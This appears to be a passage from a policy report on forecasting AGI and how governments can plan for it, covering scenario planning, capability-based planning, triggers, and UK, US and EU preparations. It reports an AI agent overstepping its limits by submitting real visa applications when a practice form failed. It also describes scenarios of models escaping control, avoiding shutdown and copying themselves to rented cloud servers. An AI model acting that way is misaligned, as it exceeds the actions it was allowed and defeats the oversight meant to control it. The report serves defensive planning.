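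Researchers can also misjudge how much AI helps them. In a METR trial in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools have since improved, so the trial is poor evidence about current productivity. It is still a reason to be cautious about companies' reports of their own progress.

Forecasters disagree about how much AI progress could accelerate. In one pilot study, AI forecasting experts gave a 20% chance that six years of progress would be compressed into two in the next few years, while superforecasters gave 8%. A theoretical study cited by Negele and colleagues estimates a 40% chance that automated AI research could compress three years of progress into four months, a ninefold acceleration. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the theoretical study assumes that AI has taken over the research.

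Another possibility, raised by Sarma and colleagues, is that AI will have to do more of the research just to maintain the present pace. If new ideas become harder to find, each improvement will take companies more work. Governments can't easily check which is happening, because the most useful evidence is in the companies' private records.

### From ability to widespread use

Defining AGI in economic terms can push its date back further, because businesses may take years to use what a laboratory has built. Programmers adopted AI coding tools widely within one to four years of their release. Medical AI that performs as well as doctors in research often needs another three to five years for approval, training and changes to hospital routines.

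Economists' forecasts of AI's effect on growth vary widely. Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add 1.1% to 1.6% to economic output over ten years. Others expect growth of more than 10% a year, which would make the economy about 2.6 times as large in a decade. Even if the economy changes slowly, the danger could come sooner, because attackers don't have to wait for businesses to reorganise.

### Why no forecaster has a track record on AGI

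Weather forecasters can check whether it rains on about 70% of the days for which they predict a 70% chance. Nobody can check AGI forecasts this way, because AGI will arrive at most once and most researchers don't think it has arrived yet. An analysis of 95 predictions about AI found that experts' dates were similar to those of non-experts and to earlier predictions that had already failed. Forecasters tended to put AGI 15 to 25 years ahead, whatever year they were writing in.

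Forecasters' success on other questions is only a limited guide to how well they can predict when AGI will arrive. AI researchers know the technology but may not be good at estimating probabilities, while superforecasters are good at short-term questions but usually know less about AI. In one tournament, the two groups still disagreed substantially about AI's dangers after months of discussion. Sarma and colleagues find no evidence that a government could use to decide how much weight to give each group.

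Some forecasts about steps towards AGI can already be checked, and experts have sometimes been too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. They gave a 50% chance that AI would solve 55% of the undergraduate-level problems by 2027 and 75% by 2030. In September 2026, the technology outlet QbitAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had solved 97.6% of the problems in the hardest tier. Epoch AI had corrected errors in the test since the forecast, so the comparison isn't exact, but progress was clearly faster than the experts had expected.

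This is a reason to take earlier dates for AGI more seriously. But mathematics is one of the fields where programs can check a model's answers, so experts may have underestimated progress there more than in other kinds of work.

Agreement between forecasting methods is weaker evidence than it appears, because many forecasters changed their minds after seeing the same language models rather than separate evidence. Sarma and colleagues see a stronger signal in how surveys, markets and models have all moved towards earlier dates. But they warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same mistakes.

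### How forecasts affect what they predict

A forecast of AGI can change when AGI arrives. Something similar happened with computer chips. In the 1960s, Gordon Moore noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling at regular intervals. Chip companies began to plan their research around this trend because they expected competitors to keep up with it. Moore later called the trend "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

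Predictions that AGI will arrive soon can attract money and talented researchers. By 2025, large technology companies were investing more than $300 billion a year in AI infrastructure, partly because they expected powerful systems soon. Some people treat this spending as independent evidence that AGI is close, although the spending may only reflect the predictions that encouraged it. Companies may also invest because they are afraid of falling behind, even if they privately doubt the predictions.

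A forecast can also help prevent what it predicts. If a forecast of early AGI alarmed the public, governments might restrict development and delay AGI. Someone looking back would struggle to tell whether the forecast had been wrong or had worked as a warning.

Governments also have a reason to avoid naming a year, because a rival might treat an official date as a sign that the government knew about a secret breakthrough. As in the earlier example of sabotage, that belief alone could provoke an attack, even if AGI were decades away.

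### Whether uncertainty excuses delay

Governments may call the date of AGI uncertain because the evidence is uncertain, but they may also be looking for a reason to wait. Most forecasts have moved earlier, which makes waiting harder to justify. Between 2022 and 2023, the survey median for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, and the date for full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. The Metaculus date is now almost four decades earlier than it was in 2020.

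Some forecasts, including Kokotajlo's and the Metaculus median, have at times shifted to later dates. In 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy said that AGI was still a decade away. Sarma and colleagues regard such changes as healthy and point out that even the revised dates are much earlier than those common five years before.

A forecaster who expects to choose an earlier date for AGI next year should choose it now. A long series of changes to earlier dates therefore suggests that forecasters reacted too slowly to progress. But a government can't assume that the next change will also be to an earlier date, because forecasters may have since corrected their mistake or overcorrected.

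AGI could also arrive well before the median forecast. In the 2023 survey, the typical researcher gave about a 25% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by the early 2030s, even though the 50% date was 2047. A government that needs five years to train specialists and pass laws should care more about the chance of AGI in those five years than about the median.

The International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too soon may commit themselves to ineffective measures, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. For example, a rule written for one generation of models could be useless for the next. This is a good reason to avoid expensive commitments that depend on a particular date, but it doesn't justify doing nothing until forecasters agree.

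Governments may not agree in time. In October 2025, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* why they were publishing an update to the first international safety report only nine months after its release. A second update followed the next month.

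## How can a government plan without knowing the date?

Governments often prepare for dangers they can't date. They usually estimate how likely each danger is and how much harm it would do, then prepare most for those that score highest. This works fairly well for floods because there are long records of them. AGI has no such record, and forecasters' dates for it are decades apart. Planners call this deep uncertainty, meaning that experts cannot agree on the probabilities or even the range of outcomes. They have developed other methods for it, most of which start from what a government would need to be able to do.

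### Why ranking risks fails

The UK government ranks dangers in a classified document, the National Security Risk Assessment, and publishes a version called the National Risk Register. The government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains that officials score each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and again for impact. A likelihood score of 1 means a chance below 0.2%, and a 5 means a chance above 25%.

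A danger's place in this ranking is uncertain if experts can't agree how likely it is. Suppose one expert puts the chance of a catastrophic AI failure in the next five years at 0.1% and another at 30%. These estimates get the lowest and highest likelihood scores, respectively. If officials multiply likelihood by harm, the two results differ 300-fold, so the danger's rank depends mostly on which expert they believe.

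The method also looks only a short way ahead. Under earlier rules, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published as evidence, officials included a risk only if there was "a credible possibility" of it occurring within two years. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, object that this limit excludes new and uncertain dangers like those of advanced AI.

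Their objection is partly out of date. The Cabinet Office (2023) extended the period to five years for non-malicious risks, such as accidents and floods, but kept it at two years for malicious risks, such as cyberattacks, because these can change much more quickly. It is unclear which period suits an incident like the Hugging Face intrusion, which was a cyberattack that nobody ordered. Even five years covers only the earlier forecasts for AGI.

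The register also separates acute risks, which are sudden events that need an emergency response, from chronic risks, which do damage over many years. The government treats AI as a chronic risk, like climate change, and assesses it separately. In reply to a parliamentary question about adding loss-of-control scenarios to the register, a minister pointed to this separate analysis and to an AI risk register kept by the science department (*Artificial Intelligence*, Jarvis, 2026). Officials must still show how AI could make acute risks worse, so AI-assisted cyberattacks do get attention. But an AI system that escaped control could itself be an emergency, and a method designed for slow changes is poorly suited to assessing it.

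A government can rank a risk correctly and still prepare for it poorly. According to Mengesha and colleagues, an influenza pandemic was at the top of the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Chair's statement* (2024) concluded that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". Officials had not anticipated that people without symptoms could spread the disease, as they did with COVID-19. NHS Providers' summary of the inquiry's findings (2024) adds that officials had planned to deal with the effects of a disease instead of preventing its spread.

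The government wrote its influenza plan in 2011 and "virtually abandoned" it when the pandemic arrived, according to the inquiry report quoted in City AM's *Covid-19 Inquiry*. Nobody had held exercises for mass testing, mass contact tracing or lockdowns.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended that planners stop relying on a single "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each danger, meaning the worst plausible version, excluding highly unlikely extremes. A single version is a poor basis for a plan because even the most likely version may be unlikely. For example, if an AI crisis could take 20 forms, and the most likely had a 15% chance of being the one that happens, a plan that worked only for that form would have an 85% chance of failing.

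### Five futures for 2030

A scenario describes a possible future in enough detail for officials to ask how their plans would work in it. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030*, published in June 2026 by the Government Office for Science, contains five. They replace the Office's scenarios from 2023 and are based on six uncertainties:

- **Capability:** how far AI improves, and in which fields it matches or exceeds people.
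- **Distribution:** how many companies and countries have the best models, and who can use them.
- **Security:** whether AI systems stay under control, and how much harm people do with them.
- **Adoption:** how widely people use AI, and how much autonomy they give it.
- **Labour displacement:** whether AI mostly replaces workers or helps them.
- **Global cooperation:** whether countries agree on rules or compete without them.

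The Office scores each from 1 to 5 to cover the range of plausible outcomes for 2030. Even a score of 1 for capability means that AI systems are substantially better than today's.

Six uncertainties can combine in a huge number of ways, so the Office had to choose among the combinations. In 2023 it used five uncertainties with two extreme outcomes each, which gave 32 combinations. It removed those that made no sense, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they considered most varied and informative. For the new set, the Office separated labour displacement from adoption and added a more hopeful scenario, Augmented Growth.

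The futures follow three trajectories. If progress slows, AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks by 2030. If it continues, AI matches most people at most of these tasks. If it takes off, AI outperforms experts at nearly all of them. In the table, a high score for security means fewer and less serious harms, but a high score for displacement means more lost jobs.

| Future | Progress | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Displacement | Cooperation |
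|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Slows | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | Slows | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | Continues | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | Continues | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | Takes off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A planner who knew the date of AGI would still not know which future to expect. AI is equally capable in the Slow Burn and Open Frontier scenarios, but the dangers are very different. In Slow Burn, defences generally keep pace with attacks. In Open Frontier, anyone can download models almost as good as the best closed ones, AI systems can run cyberattacks that last for weeks, and some escape control and avoid being shut down. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy also have the same capability score, but unemployment is stable in one and at recession levels in the other.

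The Office defines AGI as human-level or better performance across most cognitive tasks. By that definition, three of the five futures include AGI, or something very close to it, by 2030. Even so, the Office advises policymakers not to "over-fixate" on the AGI threshold.

The Office deliberately gives no probabilities. The futures overlap, and the real one will probably combine parts of several, so percentages that added up to 100 would make little sense. The Office also argues that more data or calculation can't resolve this kind of uncertainty. Probabilities might do harm if a department heard that one future had a 40% chance and planned only for it, just as officials planned only for influenza.

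But the scenarios have no probabilities attached, so a department can't use them to work out how much to spend on each future. Suppose a policy would help greatly in Take-Off but do slight harm in the other four. Officials would have to judge for themselves how likely Take-Off is before deciding whether to adopt the policy.

### How a department would test a policy

Suppose a labour ministry plans to offer displaced office workers a six-month course in supervising AI agents. To test the plan, officials would ask whether it works in each of the five futures.

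In Slow Burn, few people lose their jobs and few new jobs checking AI appear, so a small course is enough. In Open Frontier, more people lose their jobs, and most find new ones, often at lower pay. The course helps some of these people. It works best in Augmented Growth, where employers need many people to direct teams of agents.

The plan fails in Transformation Economy. Only half of the people AI replaces find new work, mostly in jobs that need manual skill, physical presence or human contact, so the ministry would be training people for jobs that barely exist. Income tax revenue also falls while welfare costs rise, so the ministry might run out of money just as demand for courses peaks. The plan fails in Take-Off too, where AI replaces even more people.

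The ministry would next look for changes that help in several futures. It could prepare courses in care work and skilled trades, and find funding that doesn't depend on income tax. It would also choose signs to watch for, such as a collapse in entry-level recruitment across many fields. This happens in both Transformation Economy and Take-Off, so it would be a reason to move money into those courses. Such signs can be hard to interpret, though. Already, fewer young Americans are getting jobs in occupations exposed to AI, but economists disagree about whether AI is the cause.

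The Office recommends two other exercises. In backcasting, officials choose the future they want and work backwards to find the steps that would lead there. In the other, they imagine a shock, such as the failure of something their plans depend on. For example, a government might agree safety checks with AI companies and then discover that nobody can evaluate a general system for all its possible uses.

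The Department of Health and Social Care has already adapted the scenarios. It assumed that AI would be highly capable, left out the two scenarios in which progress slows, and extended the other three further into the future. It then interviewed clinicians, regulators, AI companies and others about whether these three were credible. Leaving out two scenarios saved work, but it also meant that the department did not test its plans against a future in which AI falls short of expectations. In that future, a hospital could lose a lot of money on a system that never becomes reliable. The published case study explains the method but does not name any policy that changed as a result.

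### From scenarios to a list of abilities

Mengesha and colleagues think the UK scenarios stop too early, because they describe possible worlds but not what a government must be able to do in them. As a next step, they propose capability-based planning, which defence and homeland security planners already use. In this method, a "capability" is something a government can do, not something an AI system can do.

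Officials can plan for a scenario, such as an unreleased model copying itself to rented cloud computers, without knowing how likely it is. They can ask who would notice, which agency would take charge, whom it should consult and what legal powers it would need to stop the model. They can then ask such questions about many other scenarios and compare the answers.

**A government can build a library of scenarios.** Mengesha and colleagues chose four kinds of crisis: loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. For each kind, they picked three questions with two possible answers, which gives eight combinations. For cyberattacks, the questions are whether somebody intended the harm, whether many people or only a few have the technology, and whether a person approves the harmful action. They looked for a scenario to fit each combination and chose the most severe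 if several fitted. They wanted variety, so they did not try to select the most likely scenarios.

A less carefully assembled library of scenarios can distort the results. In the United States, 12 of the 15 scenarios that officials used for national emergency planning involved terrorism, so the resulting list of capabilities favoured responses to terrorism over responses to other threats.

A government can list the capabilities it might need. Each one combines an action with a target, such as containing a model that is already in use. The full list has 65 capabilities.

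Raters answer three yes-or-no questions about each capability in each scenario: Does the scenario create a need for it? Could a competent government improvise it in time? Would the response fail without it? They also score how effective the capability is and how much harm it causes, each from 1 to 3. These scales are coarse because a few raters can't make fine distinctions reliably.

A government can apply a decision rule to turn the ratings into priorities. Each rule is based on the share of scenarios in which a capability meets certain conditions.

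| Rule | Conditions for counting a capability in a scenario |
|---|---|
| No-regret | It helps at least partly and has no severe side effects |
| Decisive-only | It changes the course of the crisis and has no severe side effects |
| Do-no-harm | It helps at least partly and costs only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | It helps at least partly and has no substitute |
| Worst-case | It meets the load-bearing conditions, and the scenario threatens human existence |

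Suppose a library has ten scenarios, and the government needs to shut down a widely used model in eight of them. The shutdown helps in six of those eight, but in two of the six it also does severe harm because hospitals depend on the model. That leaves four scenarios out of ten, so the shutdown scores 40% under the no-regret rule. If it changes the course of the crisis in only one of those four, it scores 10% under the decisive-only rule.

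A no-regret measure usually means a step that is worth its cost whether AGI comes early, late or never. The rule in the table is looser because it doesn't require comparing a capability's benefits with the cost of building it.

### What the pilot found

Mengesha and colleagues tested the method on 13 of the 65 capabilities. Two of them, getting the right institutions to act and organising a joint international response, ranked near the top under almost every rule. They suggest that if this result holds up, a government could start with those two before deciding how much risk to accept.

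The exception was the decisive-only rule, under which getting institutions to act counted in only 4% of scenarios. Containing a model already in use counted in 32%, the highest share under that rule. Coordination helps in most crises but rarely ends one. Containment may end a crisis, though it is useful less often.

The agreement between the other four rules is less impressive than it looks, because they all use the same ratings and require a capability to be at least partly effective, which would tend to produce similar rankings. The one rule that requires greater effectiveness produced a different ranking.

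Mengesha and colleagues also judged that a government would usually need to prepare all but one of the 13 capabilities in advance. They measured the gap between what the scenarios demanded and what a competent government could improvise. The gap was much larger for loss of control (62%) and concentration of power (57%) than for biological threats (38%) and cyberattacks (36%), which governments already have institutions to deal with.

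Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, with no substitute for any of them. If each of the 12 had a 90% chance of working, independently of the others, all of them would work only 28% of the time (0.9¹²). A government that prepared ten of the 12 very well and neglected the other two might get little benefit from its spending.

These results show how the method works but are too limited to guide spending. No more than two people rated each capability, and both were members of the research team rather than outside experts. A complete assessment would cover 65 capabilities in 28 scenarios, or 1,820 combinations, each needing several judgements from several people. Governments have never used some of these capabilities, so even an expert could only make an informed guess about how well they would work.

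Leaving out probabilities doesn't make the method neutral, because every scenario then counts equally and a library with many loss-of-control scenarios will favour the capabilities they need. Mengesha and colleagues compared their scenarios with the five UK futures and found that each scenario could happen in at least two futures, but most fitted Take-Off better than Slow Burn. A government that expected slow progress could reasonably object that the list prepares it mainly for fast progress.

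One of the recommendations depends very little on the ratings. A government can name a lead institution for each kind of crisis now, and check whether its officials already know the people they would need help from at AI companies and allied agencies. Both steps require few resources and are hard to carry out once a crisis has begun.

### Triggers instead of dates

Capability-based planning identifies what a government should have but not when it should pay for it. A government can decide when by using a trigger, an observable event agreed in advance that prompts it to review or change policy. A trigger can work without a forecast because the government acts when the event happens, whether in 2028 or 2045.

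Some AI companies have adopted if-then commitments, which work in a similar way. For example, a company might promise that if a model can guide a beginner through making a biological weapon, the company won't release it without stronger safeguards. Mengesha and colleagues see several weaknesses in these promises. Companies set different thresholds, outsiders can't reliably confirm whether a model has crossed one, and competition gives companies a reason not to slow down. The promises also bind only the company, so they don't specify what the government should do when a model crosses a threshold.

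Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments use different triggers for different policies. Security policy should respond to demonstrated ability. A model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern even before the company releases it, because somebody could steal or misuse it. Governments therefore need access to unreleased models and staff who can test them. They also have to judge whether a new ability makes a practical difference, since an attacker may face other obstacles.

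A government can adjust its labour policy in response to observed effects, such as job losses, falling wages and changes in productivity. A laboratory result doesn't put anyone out of work by itself, and a government that reacted to every impressive demonstration would waste money. But passing laws and setting up benefits and training can take years, so the government has to have them in place before they are needed.

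A trigger is useful only if the time between the trigger and the harm is longer than the time needed to respond, a test much like Mosca's inequality for encryption. Suppose entry-level hiring collapses one year before mass unemployment, and a new benefit system takes three years to set up. If the government waits for the collapse before starting work, help will arrive two years late. If it has already done the legal and technical work and needs only six months to begin payments, they can start six months before mass unemployment.

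Sarma and colleagues think governments should support research and train specialists continuously, even if other policies wait for a trigger, because stopping and restarting whenever forecasts change is expensive.

### Doubts about automatic tripwires

Sarma and colleagues suggest two events that should make governments reconsider plans that assume AGI will arrive late. The first is when AI systems become able to complete software projects lasting several weeks without help. The second is when AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research.

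Both events would be hard to confirm. METR's tests can't yet reliably measure tasks that long, and the research that Anthropic says Claude "leads" under supervision may not count as automated. Officials and companies could argue for months about whether either had happened.

Sarma and colleagues therefore warn against treating such indicators as tripwires that set off a fixed response. AI has already passed professional exams and mastered tests that researchers expected to stay difficult for years, and no single achievement led to a dramatic change in policy. People find it hard to choose a meaningful threshold in advance, and the right response depends on circumstances they can't foresee. For example, a rule that ordered all data centres to shut down when a model reached a certain score could do great damage if the score came from a measurement error.

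The opposite danger is that a trigger leads to a review but no further action. If policy didn't change after earlier achievements, it may not change after the next one either. A government could reduce this danger by deciding in advance who will carry out the review, when they must finish and which powers they will have ready. It could also make a few cheap, reversible steps automatic, such as extra testing, and leave drastic ones to ministers.

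### Does under-preparing cost more?

People who want governments to prepare for early AGI often argue that preparing too late would be worse than preparing too early. If AGI arrives in the early 2030s and governments aren't ready, companies might release dangerous systems without safeguards, and officials might have to write rules during a crisis. If governments prepare now and AGI doesn't arrive until 2050, they will have paid early for specialists, testing laboratories and monitoring, which are useful in any case.

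Sarma and colleagues raise several objections. Money spent on a speculative danger isn't available for present problems. Rules written too early could favour large companies that can afford to comply, discourage openly available models and restrict AI tools that defenders need. These losses are easy to overlook because nobody can count the inventions that researchers never attempted. The argument for precaution can also justify almost any amount of spending, because somebody can always describe a catastrophe large enough to make more spending seem worthwhile.

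One approach is to favour measures that are useful whenever AGI comes, such as technical expertise in government, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways to track progress and forums where countries can coordinate. Other policies depend on the date. Strict safety requirements in the near term make sense mainly if AGI is close, while waiting to see how jobs change makes sense mainly if it isn't. Officials who choose a policy that depends on the date should say which date they are assuming and reconsider if the evidence changes.

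Another weakness in the case for preparing now is that some of these measures take years to put in place, so they might not be ready if AGI came within the next few years. Sarma and colleagues conclude that governments should start immediately and prioritize the measures they can finish quickly.

### A worked example

The table uses invented numbers to show how much a government's choice depends on when AGI arrives. Suppose the government can wait, build capacity (hire specialists, set up testing and hold exercises) or launch an emergency programme with strict rules and heavy spending, and that AGI comes either early or late. Each loss includes both the harm done by AGI and the cost of the policy.

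| Policy | Loss if AGI comes early | Loss if AGI comes late | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 100 | 0 | 60 |
| Build capacity | 55 | 5 | 15 |
| Emergency programme | 40 | 30 | 30 |

Regret is the difference between a government's loss and the smallest loss it could have had if it had known the date. If AGI comes early, the emergency programme is the best choice, with a loss of 40. A government that waited loses 100, so its regret is 60. If AGI comes late, waiting is the best choice, and a government that built capacity has a regret of 5. Building capacity has a worst regret of 15, the smallest of the three choices, so a government that wanted to avoid a very bad mistake would choose it without needing any probabilities.

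But worst regret takes no account of how likely each outcome is. If there were only a 1% chance of early AGI, waiting would cost 1 on average and building capacity 5.5, yet the regret rule would still recommend capacity. It is therefore worth checking the average losses too. If p is the chance that AGI comes early, they are:

- wait: 100p
- build capacity: 55p + 5(1 − p) = 5 + 50p
- emergency programme: 40p + 30(1 − p) = 30 + 10p

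Building capacity is better than waiting if p, the chance of early AGI, is above 10%, and better than the emergency programme if p is below 62.5%. Two ministers who put that chance at 15% and 60% should therefore choose the same policy, even though they disagree strongly. If the specialists and laboratories also saved the government 5 by being useful for other work, building capacity would have no net cost when AGI came late, which would make it a no-regret measure.

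The example also illustrates the objection that a large enough catastrophe justifies anything. If all the losses from early AGI were 100 times as large, the emergency programme would have the lowest average loss whenever p was above about 1.6%. The choice would then depend mostly on how large a disaster somebody had imagined.

Now suppose that building capacity barely works and reduces the loss from early AGI only from 100 to 95. Its average loss becomes 5 + 90p, which is lower than the average loss from waiting only if p is above 50%. But the emergency programme has the lowest average loss whenever p is above a third, and waiting has the lowest whenever p is below a third, so building capacity is no longer the best choice at any probability.

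A government may learn more from finding out whether its preparations work than from another estimate of the date. If they work, it can make the same choice across most of the range of probabilities, and if not, they aren't worth buying even with an accurate forecast.

The UK's influenza plan failed when the country needed it, and officials might have discovered its weaknesses if they had practised mass testing and contact tracing. The inquiry's chair, Lady Hallett, recommended testing the new pandemic strategy at least every three years. A government could test its AI plans the same way. Officials could spend a day acting as if a model had copied itself to rented cloud computers, and find out whether anyone had authority to switch those computers off.

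## What have governments prepared, and what is missing?

Britain, the United States and the European Union all have some way to examine AI models and learn of incidents, but in December 2026 most of these arrangements still depended on AI companies' cooperation. Officials designed few of them with AGI in mind, but some would help, because a government that can contain today's agents has made a start on containing more general ones.

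### Testing models before release

AISI tests frontier models for the UK government, usually with the developers' agreement. On 12 October 2026 the Cabinet Office announced that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, following work with developers and the US government. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, urged companies not to release any system whose risks they couldn't adequately control, but the request wasn't binding.

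The United States also relies on companies to agree to oversight. In June, President Trump ordered a voluntary system that lets officials examine frontier models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). On 29 September, leaders of Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised to set up controls that monitor its models, have an internal team and then an outside auditor check those controls, and have a board committee read the audits and make sure the company fixes any problems.

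Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) points out that it has no formal enforcement mechanism. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which is investigating several AI companies, might still pursue a company that broke its promises, since it can act against deceptive business practices and has long treated broken privacy promises as deceptive. However, it's hard to prove that a company has broken a promise that is only a few lines long.

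The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them for serious risks, reduce those risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the law as enacted has allowed the European Commission to evaluate a model itself, require its developer to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

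But the law doesn't require the Commission's approval before release, and it exempts much of the research and testing that companies do before a model reaches the market. Many of the agent incidents of 2026 happened during internal tests, so lawyers could argue about how far the law covers them.

Testing is useful whether AGI comes early, late or never, because today's models can already do harm. A voluntary system is most likely to fail if AGI comes early, because that is when a developer in a close race has the most to gain by skipping a test. If AGI comes late, lawmakers will have time to use the results of voluntary testing to decide which tests to make compulsory.

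### Learning of incidents

In October, Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department between May and August. Hoefer (2026) explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the model was supposed to fill out a practice form, but when it didn't load, the model found the real form online and used that. The department processed none of the applications, and Anthropic itself reported the incident.

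The Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force that Trump had announced on 4 October, responded that AI developers must immediately disclose such incidents. It put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing the disclosure process. NIST, the NSA and CISA then published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training.

The word "must" overstated what the law required. On 17 October the head of the task force, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, was still considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The task force has 120 days to make its recommendations, so they are due in early February 2027. MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force* reports that Senator Mark Warner welcomed Clayton's appointment but complained that nobody knew what authority Clayton would have.

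The UK government said on 12 October that it would look at how to identify and report near misses, and that it might strengthen its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to cover loss of control. A week later it proposed an amendment to help officials learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats. Secondary legislation will set out the details after consultation with industry, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

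Smith (2026) objects in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the amendment would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. This is a fair concern, but a law that covered only domestic companies would miss cases like the Medicare breach, in which an American company's agent entered an Australian system. Parliament could reduce the risk of misuse by limiting inspections to companies whose models had caused a serious incident in Britain.

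Existing mandatory reporting rules also have gaps. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* describes two that affected the Hugging Face intrusion. Officials in California, OpenAI's home state, said the intrusion did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the EU, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation. Australia plans to introduce its own reporting requirement.

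Reports of near misses would be most valuable if AGI came early, because they might be the only warning. They would still be useful if AGI never came, since ordinary AI agents cause incidents too.

### Hardening infrastructure

The UK's NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks in the year covered by its November 2026 review, and 80 of the attacks were nationally significant, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*. Most successful attackers exploited known flaws, weak passwords or people's trust. techUK's *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them* (2026) adds that the AI use the NCSC saw in real attacks had not produced a new class of attack. Fixing ordinary weaknesses is therefore worth the money regardless of when or whether AGI arrives.

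The UK's largest new project, Cyber Shield, is a five-year programme announced in 2026 to build automated defences on a national scale. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) provides the platform and data, and companies build the tools. But the NCSC thinks attackers will probably have used AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on the country's critical infrastructure by 2028, about three years before the programme is due to end.

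The cyber bill would impose legal duties on more operators of essential services, but small organisations mostly get advice and discounts. A new £2.4 million fund pays 75% of the cost when a small or medium-sized business first gets a Cyber Essentials certificate, which shows that it has basic protections. If the discount averaged £300, the fund would help 8,000 of the country's more than five million businesses. The NCSC expects the gap to widen between organisations that can afford AI-enabled defence and those with old technology and little money.

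In the United States, the post-quantum deadlines bind federal agencies, but companies and local utilities own much of the country's infrastructure. On 1 December, speakers from OpenAI, the internet provider Comcast and other organisations discussed catastrophic AI risk at a conference in Washington. Keith (2026) reports in *AI Cybersecurity Risks Put Pressure on Next Congress to Establish Safeguards* that experts there urged AI developers and infrastructure providers to cooperate more.

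### Responding to an emergency

One American law explicitly requires planning for AGI. Section 1535 of the defence authorisation act for 2026, which became law in December 2025, required the secretary of defense to establish an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The committee must meet quarterly and report to Congress by 31 January 2027, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. Lawfare reports that the committee's senior defence officials must forecast AI development, assess adversaries' progress and plan for advanced systems such as AGI.

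The duty applies to the Pentagon but not to AI companies or civilian agencies. It also requires only studying and writing policy, which falls short of having people ready to respond. The January report should give Congress its first good chance to see whether the committee has produced a usable plan.

In January 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* found that the US government had not yet developed robust contingency plans for future AI systems that cause widespread harm. The report is based on a forum with about 80 participants and was funded by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. It suggests a coordination centre modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center, which combines intelligence and planning from many agencies.

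The finding predates the Super Intelligence Force, a task force whose job includes planning responses to AI threats. The task force could become such a centre, but so far it has a deadline for a report and has not published an emergency plan.

In the UK, the NCSC and AISI are working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. The Cabinet Office expects a major incident could develop faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments are used to, and says dealing with it will take new expertise. An emergency plan for agents would already be useful. If AGI came early, that plan might be the only one available, and if it hadn't been tested, it could fail as badly as Britain's influenza plan did.

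### Cushioning workers

The UK government has promised to invest in an AI Economics Institute, local AI partnerships and new routes into specialist AI, cybersecurity and chip-design work. The CBI, which represents British employers, welcomed this but wants AI training for the whole workforce. Such training would help most if AGI came late or never, since AGI might also learn to do the jobs people had trained for.

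Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists finance, energy, transport, agriculture, water and biosecurity among the areas that the US task force will reportedly examine, but not unemployment.

Both countries have unemployment benefits, which people can claim as a legal right. But these benefits are meant for people who will soon find other work, and in most American states they last no more than 26 weeks. A government could prepare for longer unemployment by passing a law that automatically extends benefits once the unemployment rate reaches a certain level. The extension would cost little unless unemployment rose that high.

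### Talking to rivals

In September 2026 Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses "super intelligence" instead of "AI".

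The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If agents from an American company's test broke into a Chinese power grid, Beijing might think that Washington had ordered an attack. But its value depends on details. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether the agreement defines an "incident" and who will be at each end of the line. Officials also can't explain an incident they haven't heard about. OpenAI took 83 days to notify Australia of the Medicare breach, and for most of that time American officials probably couldn't have explained it over a hotline.

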